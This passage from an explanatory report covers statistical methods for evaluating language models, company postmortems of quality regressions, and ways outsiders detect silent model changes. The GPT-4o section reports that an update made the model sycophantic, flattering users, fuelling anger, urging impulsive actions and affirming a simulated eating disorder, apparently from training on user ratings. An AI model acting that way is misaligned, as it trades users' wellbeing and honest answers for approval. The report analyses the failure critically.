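Suppose the assistant always gets 63 of the 105 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 42. Its expected score is 80%. Each uncertain question has a variance of 0.25, so *W* is 42 × 0.25 / 105 = 0.10. *B* is 0.06, and their sum is 0.16, the same as 0.80 × 0.20 in the simple formula.

| Runs of the test | Standard error for these 105 questions | Standard error for all questions of the kind |
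|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

After 100 runs, the shop knows almost exactly how well the assistant does on this test, but its estimate for similar questions still has a standard error of 2.4 points. Only more questions can reduce that error. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 105 questions as 1,050 separate questions, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points here instead of 2.6.

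To estimate *W*, an evaluator calculates the variance of each question's results across the runs and averages these variances. Some evaluators instead measure only how much the overall score varies from run to run. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this second estimate had about 500 times the variance of the first (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). The second estimate also applies only to the questions in the test. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on how much the overall score varies between runs.

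The right standard error depends on the claim. The shop needs the one for its usual 105 questions if it wants to know whether the assistant now behaves differently on them. It needs the larger one if it wants to tell its managers how often the assistant answers such questions correctly. Even the larger one doesn't account for any gap between neat test questions and real customers' messages, and that gap can be much larger than the standard error.

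Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is 67%. At zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets right every question on which its chance was above one half, and the score rises to 75%. The score at zero is therefore not an estimate of the score at 1. Lowering the temperature may not reduce the overall uncertainty either. On a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total uncertainty at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from differences between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

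### NIST's statistical model

NIST gave this distinction official names in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential similar questions "generalized accuracy". They compared ways of estimating both for 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

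Besides simple averages, they used generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A basic model of this type gives each language model *j* an ability *a* and each question *i* a difficulty *d*, and relates them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = a_j − d_i

A language model with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. After estimating how widely the difficulties vary, the evaluator can calculate the expected score on new questions from the same population.

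According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond but different confidence intervals. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, made the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide because it includes uncertainty about questions that aren't on the test. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but wider than necessary. Using several runs per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then say that one model did better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at this kind of science question.

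The estimated difficulties are useful for checking the test itself. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. They have more trouble checking whether the questions are a fair sample, since nobody drew GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions at random from a list of all difficult science questions. "Generalized" therefore refers to an imagined set of similar questions, and the result isn't a reliable guide for a buyer with a different kind of question in mind.

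### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

NIST's analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on any single table question than on a single logic question, but varied more from one table question to another.

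How much an assistant's results vary between runs matters to anyone who has to rely on its answers. Two assistants might each complete 70% of tasks, one by always succeeding on the same 70% and the other by having a 70% chance of success on every task, every time. If each task is run five times, the first assistant succeeds all five times on 70% of tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A business can find out which tasks the first assistant fails and give them to staff, but it can't do this with the second, which may fail on any task.

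Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily from the early 2024 models to the late 2025 ones, but a combined measure of reliability improved only marginally. That measure includes resistance to rewording and how well agents predict their own failures, so it doesn't measure repeatability alone. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary, and the tests don't cover any models from 2026. The findings do support the recommendation to run each task several times and report the variation for each task as well as the average.

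### Comparing two versions

Suppose the provider updates the model and the assistant's score falls from 80% to 77%. If the old and new versions answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is:

SE_separate = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

With 105 questions each, this is 5.7 points, so a fall of 3 points could easily be chance.

Giving both versions the same questions is better, because a hard question is usually hard for both. The evaluator subtracts one result from the other for each question and works with the differences:

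SE_paired = (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

With right-or-wrong marking, the difference between the two versions on each question is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 when both are right or both are wrong. If 10% of the results change, the standard error for 105 questions falls to 3.1 points. This requires no extra testing, since evaluators normally use the same questions for both versions, but they need to keep the result for every question because this standard error can't be calculated from two published averages.

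Pairing helps more when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats their results as separate. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over enough runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### How many questions does it take to detect a fall of 3 points?

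An evaluator can answer this before running the test. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the change if it is real. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. With *V* as the variance of the difference for a single question and δ as the change to detect, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

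For a fall from 80% to 77% on separate sets of questions, the variances of the two versions add up:

V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.3371

n = 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 questions for each version

Now suppose both versions answer the same questions and 10% of the results change. For a net fall of 3 points, 6.5% of questions must go from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right:

V = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

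n = 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 864 questions

Pairing cuts the number of questions needed by about 70%. This assumes that 10% of results change, a share the evaluator has to estimate from earlier data. Wang found that, for many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. In this example, that would mean about 16% of results change and the test would need roughly 1,400 questions. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

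A test with 105 questions is far too small for this purpose. With separate question sets, it would detect a real fall of 3 points only about 8% of the time. On a test the size of GPQA-Diamond (198 questions), one run by each model can reliably detect only gaps of at least 13.2 points under Miller's illustrative assumptions, and ten runs lower this to 7.5. When an evaluator reports "no significant difference" on a test like this, readers should ask how large a difference it could have missed.

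### When the test is small

All these calculations assume that an average score follows a normal, bell-shaped curve, which is a good approximation only with enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators shouldn't rely on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails most clearly when a score is perfect. If an assistant answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the assistant could never make a mistake.

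The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, avoids this. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a score of 20 out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 84 out of 105, it runs from 71% to 87%, close to the simple interval of 72% to 88%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Wang considers the normal approximation acceptable above 100 questions, and the choice of method makes little practical difference for a score near 80%. But Bowyer and colleagues make the better case for everyday practice, because the alternatives are just as easy to run and evaluators who use them don't have to judge whether a test is large enough. The choice matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, such as when evaluators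 count rare failures.

For a small paired comparison, an evaluator can use the sign test, which doesn't rely on the normal curve. The evaluator sets aside the questions whose results stayed the same and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. Suppose 10 of the shop's 105 results change after an update. If eight get worse and two get better, the score falls by 5.7 points, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. If nine get worse and one gets better, the figure is 2%, which most evaluators would accept as evidence of a real change.

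That 2% applies to a single planned comparison. An evaluator who compares 20 pairs of identical systems, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. Rerunning a test every day until it shows a significant drop also raises the risk of a false alarm. Standard corrections require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, applies them to every pair of models in the test, including pairs an evaluator might have preferred to leave out of the report.

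## Why did companies' own tests miss faults that users noticed?

Companies that serve language models must compare versions whenever they change something, and they mostly rely on four checks. An offline test puts prepared questions to the new version before any customer sees it. In an expert spot check, experienced staff talk to the new version and judge how it behaves. An A/B test gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one. A staged rollout releases the update to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong.

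In three incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, the companies released changes that passed such checks but then drew complaints from users. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the detailed accounts both companies published.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them.

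This update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

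OpenAI then tested the combined model. The offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update.

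The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because its measures included the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that wins approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. With more users, the test would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model. The harm may also take longer to appear than a short test lasts. OpenAI blamed itself in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for focusing on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

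OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The expert testers were right, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they had felt uneasy about every update, their warning would have been hard to act on.

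### Three server faults at Anthropic

The second incident involved the software that serves the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September.

The first began on 5 August, when some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming option that accepted up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A person whose first message reached the wrong server would probably stay there for the rest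 of the conversation.

Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose they were right 20 percentage points less often. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points. At 16%, it would fall by 3.2 points, which would still take hundreds of questions to detect reliably. But a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see the full 20-point drop on those requests, while a colleague on another server would see no change. Both could post accurate reports online that seemed to contradict each other.

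The second fault came from an incorrect setting that Anthropic deployed on its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history:

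1. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the software could then disagree about which token was most probable, and the best token sometimes disappeared from the candidates.
2. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed this at a temperature of zero and added a workaround.
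3. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens. They believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so they removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong candidates.

Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, a small model, and later found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same cause. It was never able to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there too.

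Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had deployed changes to small groups first. Its benchmarks missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a syntax error, sees the program fail and corrects the line, the benchmark records a success even though the user saw the error. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose ordinary variation between runs can hide a small decline.

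Complaints had begun in early August, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month because the complaints were numerous and persistent. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they meant that an engineer might know people were getting bad answers without being able to see the prompts needed to reproduce them. Some faults can be found without reading conversations. A program can count stray Thai characters, for example, but a subtle loss of reasoning ability is much harder to detect that way.

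### Claude Code gets worse while the model stays the same

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces this to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API and the software that runs the models were unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says explicitly that the model weights were also unaffected. So an evaluator who sent test questions straight to the API that spring could have correctly reported that nothing had changed.

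| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests did show the effect of the first change. At high effort, the Opus 4.6 model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good trade and made medium the default, but users disagreed. The company announced the change in the program and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default, so Anthropic eventually restored the old one.

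The second change was meant to save time and money when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. After a period of inactivity, the servers discard their stored calculations for a conversation and have to process the whole text again. Anthropic decided to shorten that text by deleting old reasoning once, after an hour's pause, but a bug caused the deletion to happen again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The repeated deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored calculations, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

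A later result from OpenAI, a competitor, suggests how much this kind of loss can matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a model's score on puzzle games tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings. One retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long conversation. We can't use this result to estimate the damage in Claude Code because it reflects both settings together, on a different model and task.

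The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

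The third change, released with Opus 4.7, added a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

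Anthropic doesn't identify that test, give its size or report a margin of error. Withdrawing the instruction was still reasonable, because the same drop in two models is less likely to be chance and removing one instruction from a prompt has little downside. But the instruction was in use for only four days in mid-April, so it can't have caused complaints that began in early March.

### Which check could have found each fault?

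The middle column below follows from how each fault worked, and the last gives the nearest change that the company promised.

| Fault | A check that could have detected it | Promised change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Offline test of responses to users' false or harmful claims | Sycophancy tests before release, and power to block a launch over behaviour |
| Misrouted requests | The same test questions sent continuously through the live service, with separate results for each group of servers | Continuous quality tests on production systems |
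| Stray characters | Automatic search for characters from unexpected scripts | This check, added to the deployment process |
| Compiler bug | Comparison of the chosen candidates with an exact calculation, at many batch sizes | Tests that better separate working from broken software, and an exact method in place of the shortcut |
| Lower effort | A trial release that asked users whether they accepted the trade | Longer trials, broader tests and gradual rollouts |
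| Deleted reasoning | Automatic session that pauses for over an hour and then continues | More staff on the public version, and better automated code review |
| Length instruction | Broad set of coding tasks, with and without the instruction | Broad tests for every system prompt change, and removal of one line at a time |

Several of these promises closely match the causes of the faults. Replacing the faulty shortcut removes the compiler bug, and a search for stray characters would detect the same corruption within minutes if it ran on live answers. Testing the system prompt line by line is how Anthropic found the harmful instruction.

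Anthropic's response to the deleted reasoning is weaker. It wants more employees to use the public version of Claude Code, but staff had already tested external versions, and the display change hid the bug there too. It also lists no automatic test for sessions that resume after a long pause. Automated review looks more promising. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code changes and the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. It also gives no false-alarm rate, and people would soon ignore a reviewer that wrongly flagged one in ten harmless changes.

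Gradual rollouts help only if someone can detect a difference between users who have the change and users who don't. Anthropic released changes to small groups first in 2025 and still missed all three server faults. A small group may also lack the people who would run into the problem, such as programmers who leave sessions open over lunch.

A sycophancy test covers a failure that OpenAI now knows about. The company's promise to block a launch over behaviour even when A/B results are good is more important, because it could also stop an update with a fault that nobody has written a test for. The drawback is that testers' doubts will sometimes delay harmless updates. OpenAI also planned an optional early-testing phase. Volunteers may give the company more information than thumbs-up ratings do, but people who volunteer to test software are unlikely to resemble ChatGPT's other users.

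The incident of March 2026 is only limited evidence against the promises Anthropic made in September 2025, because those promises concerned the servers and the later faults were in Claude Code. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that the API was unaffected, which may mean that its checks on the servers had improved.

### Independent evidence

Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' servers or test results, but they can compare a company's statements over time. Anthropic's explanation grew considerably in 2025. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted an early notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a single software rollout. Anthropic later added Opus 3 in *Model output quality* (2025), a log of updates that ended on 17 September. In the full account, the problem dated back to 5 August and affected up to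 five models.

In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The company later described some of the changes as improvements that users had wanted. Many customers suspected that it was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose, although it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort and shorter conversations save both computing power and time, and outsiders cannot check which of these mattered more to the company.

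The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. The average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to the news site Claw Times.

Laurenzo's report also claimed that reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the programmers' forum Hacker News, said that a new setting hid the reasoning from saved files without reducing it, which could mislead anyone who measured it from those files. That is a fair objection to the 67% figure, but it doesn't affect the count of code reads, which remain visible even when the reasoning is hidden.

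The timing also counts against Anthropic's account, because a change made in March cannot have caused a decline in February. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, which Anthropic's published account omits. This was a switch on 9 February to letting the model set how long it reasons. A forum user who identified as the report's author replied that the problem persisted with that feature off and effort at its maximum. If so, neither of the two changes Cherny mentioned explains it. The same user blamed secret rationing at busy times, but the thread contains no direct proof of this.

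Other figures from that spring are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, a single number that combines defects, security problems and completion rates. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those tests compare different models and the results are almost the same, so they are very little help in judging whether Claude Code got worse in March.

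### Later faults in OpenAI's Codex

Complaints are unreliable too. Willison (2025) noted that they are often unfounded, and a company that investigated every burst would waste a lot of effort. But an investigation that finds no large problem can still miss a real fault. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into claims that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no conclusive large cause, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems.

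*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by an outside developer, Fitch, traces a remaining fault to a security measure that first reached users on 1 October. The measure changed some of the settings that Codex passed to the programs it launched, and those programs then switched to other ways of working without showing an error. This happened only in the public release, on certain computers. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce the fault, more than three months after the faulty version came out. The published fix supports Fitch's diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many of the autumn's complaints this fault caused.

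OpenAI found the next problem much faster. On 15 May 2026, it began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse, and it applied a remedy about eight hours later, according to a copy of its status updates in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The head of Codex wrote that the team had fixed two faults that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance. Editor J notes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that OpenAI then gave no formal account of the faults, so outsiders can't tell which of its tests should have caught them.

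## How can outsiders tell that a model has changed under the same name?

Users who suspect that a model has got worse rarely have careful measurements from before the change. In 2023, though, OpenAI's API offered both the March and June versions of GPT-4, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou could ask both the same questions for *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They reported large drift, meaning change over time in how a system behaves under one name. Critics soon disputed what their most famous result meant.

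### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The result came from questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

A model can get full marks on such a test by always answering "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version checked for factors. The March version listed the possible factors and then asserted, without dividing, that none worked. On this view, OpenAI's later training had changed GPT-4's behaviour, namely its usual guess, but nothing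 showed that the model had lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the overall fall shrank.

| Correct answers from GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The two teams tested different numbers, which probably explains why the March version's 70.4% on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's result. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and many are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor that small. The March version could probably spot easy factors and guessed "prime" when it found none.

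The balanced test doesn't show whether GPT-4 lost an ability either. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap on the original prompt came from the steps that the March version wrote out. Testing whether the June version could still do the task would have required finding a prompt that made it write out its steps too.

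A change in behaviour can still break a product that runs a model's replies directly, even when the code in those replies has improved. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for short programs and submitted the replies unedited to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

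Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, and 27% of its answers changed between March and June. As a control, they ran each version twice, and the two runs disagreed on only 2.8% of answers (March) or 7.0% (June). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls comparing a model with itself a null test. It recommends one for any claim of drift, along with a statement of the smallest change the measurement could have detected.

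### What a pinned version promises

The March and June versions had separate addresses in OpenAI's API, so a company could keep using the March version after June. A pinned version is an address that the provider says will keep serving the same model. The provider can switch any other address to a new version at any time under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an unpinned address. Within two months, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

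Pinning has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its pinned versions for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. The software that serves the weights can also change or fail, as happened with Anthropic's server faults in 2025. Customers have to trust the provider's claim that a pinned version has stayed the same, unless they can measure changes themselves.

### Tracking the probability of one token

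Some APIs return the log probabilities of the leading candidates along with each token. A probability of 60%, for instance, has a natural logarithm of −0.51. These numbers can reveal a small change in a model even when its text stays the same. In December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a cheap test:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for a single token, with the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
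2. Repeat the request several times, because batching and differences in hardware make the numbers fluctuate.
3. Do the same in a later period.
4. Average each candidate's log probability within each period. If a candidate is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences over all *n* candidates:

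S = (1/n) Σ_i | ā_i(before) − ā_i(after) |

6. Pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate *S*. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of these splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.

This last step is a permutation test. Suppose there are only two candidates, "X" and "It", and four replies on each of two days:

| Day | Log probabilities of "X" | Average | Log probabilities of "It" | Average |
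|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Friday | −0.60, −0.62, −0.59, −0.61 | −0.605 | −1.10, −1.08, −1.12, −1.10 | −1.10 |

Both averages moved by 0.10, so *S* is 0.10. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four, and only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped give a distance that large. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold, so the test reports a change. "X" is still the most probable token, and its probability has only fallen from 60% to 55%, so a user would probably not notice the change.

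Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others. One was a small MMLU test of 100 algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, was developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin and compares the text of longer answers. If two sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The method counts the positions at which two answers match:

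distance = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a distance this large.

For the comparison, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting weights or adding random noise. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method gives a changed model a larger distance than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

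| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its price, which matters for a check that has to run indefinitely. DailyBench, an earlier project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Log-probability tracking was also better at finding some very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the MMLU test needed a deletion of about 6% and model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a cheaper form of extra training that alters the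 weights much less.

### Suspected changes at ten providers

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's address for one model. They replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule that compared neighbouring windows of 24 replies. They flagged a change only if the distance between the windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The distance of 0.10 in the example would have been too small to be flagged.

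| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
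| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. OpenAI's count of zero is more informative, because its endpoints would have shown about six changes at the overall rate. Those endpoints included a pinned version of GPT-4o, which is some evidence that pinning can work, though the rule could have missed smaller changes.

Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but they also made up most of the endpoints. None of the changes has outside confirmation. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

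The method can detect real changes that don't matter to users. At Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new chips. It can miss changes that users do notice, such as a setting that shortens long answers without affecting the first token. It couldn't have found the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code, because they didn't change the API.

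The biggest obstacle is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) did. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes the test more expensive. A dishonest provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and send it to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues sensibly propose the method as a cheap first check, with a fuller test to follow if it detects a change.

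### Does a host serve the model it advertises?

With an open model, an outsider can download the weights and compare a host's answers with those from a known original. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this without needing log probabilities from the host:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.
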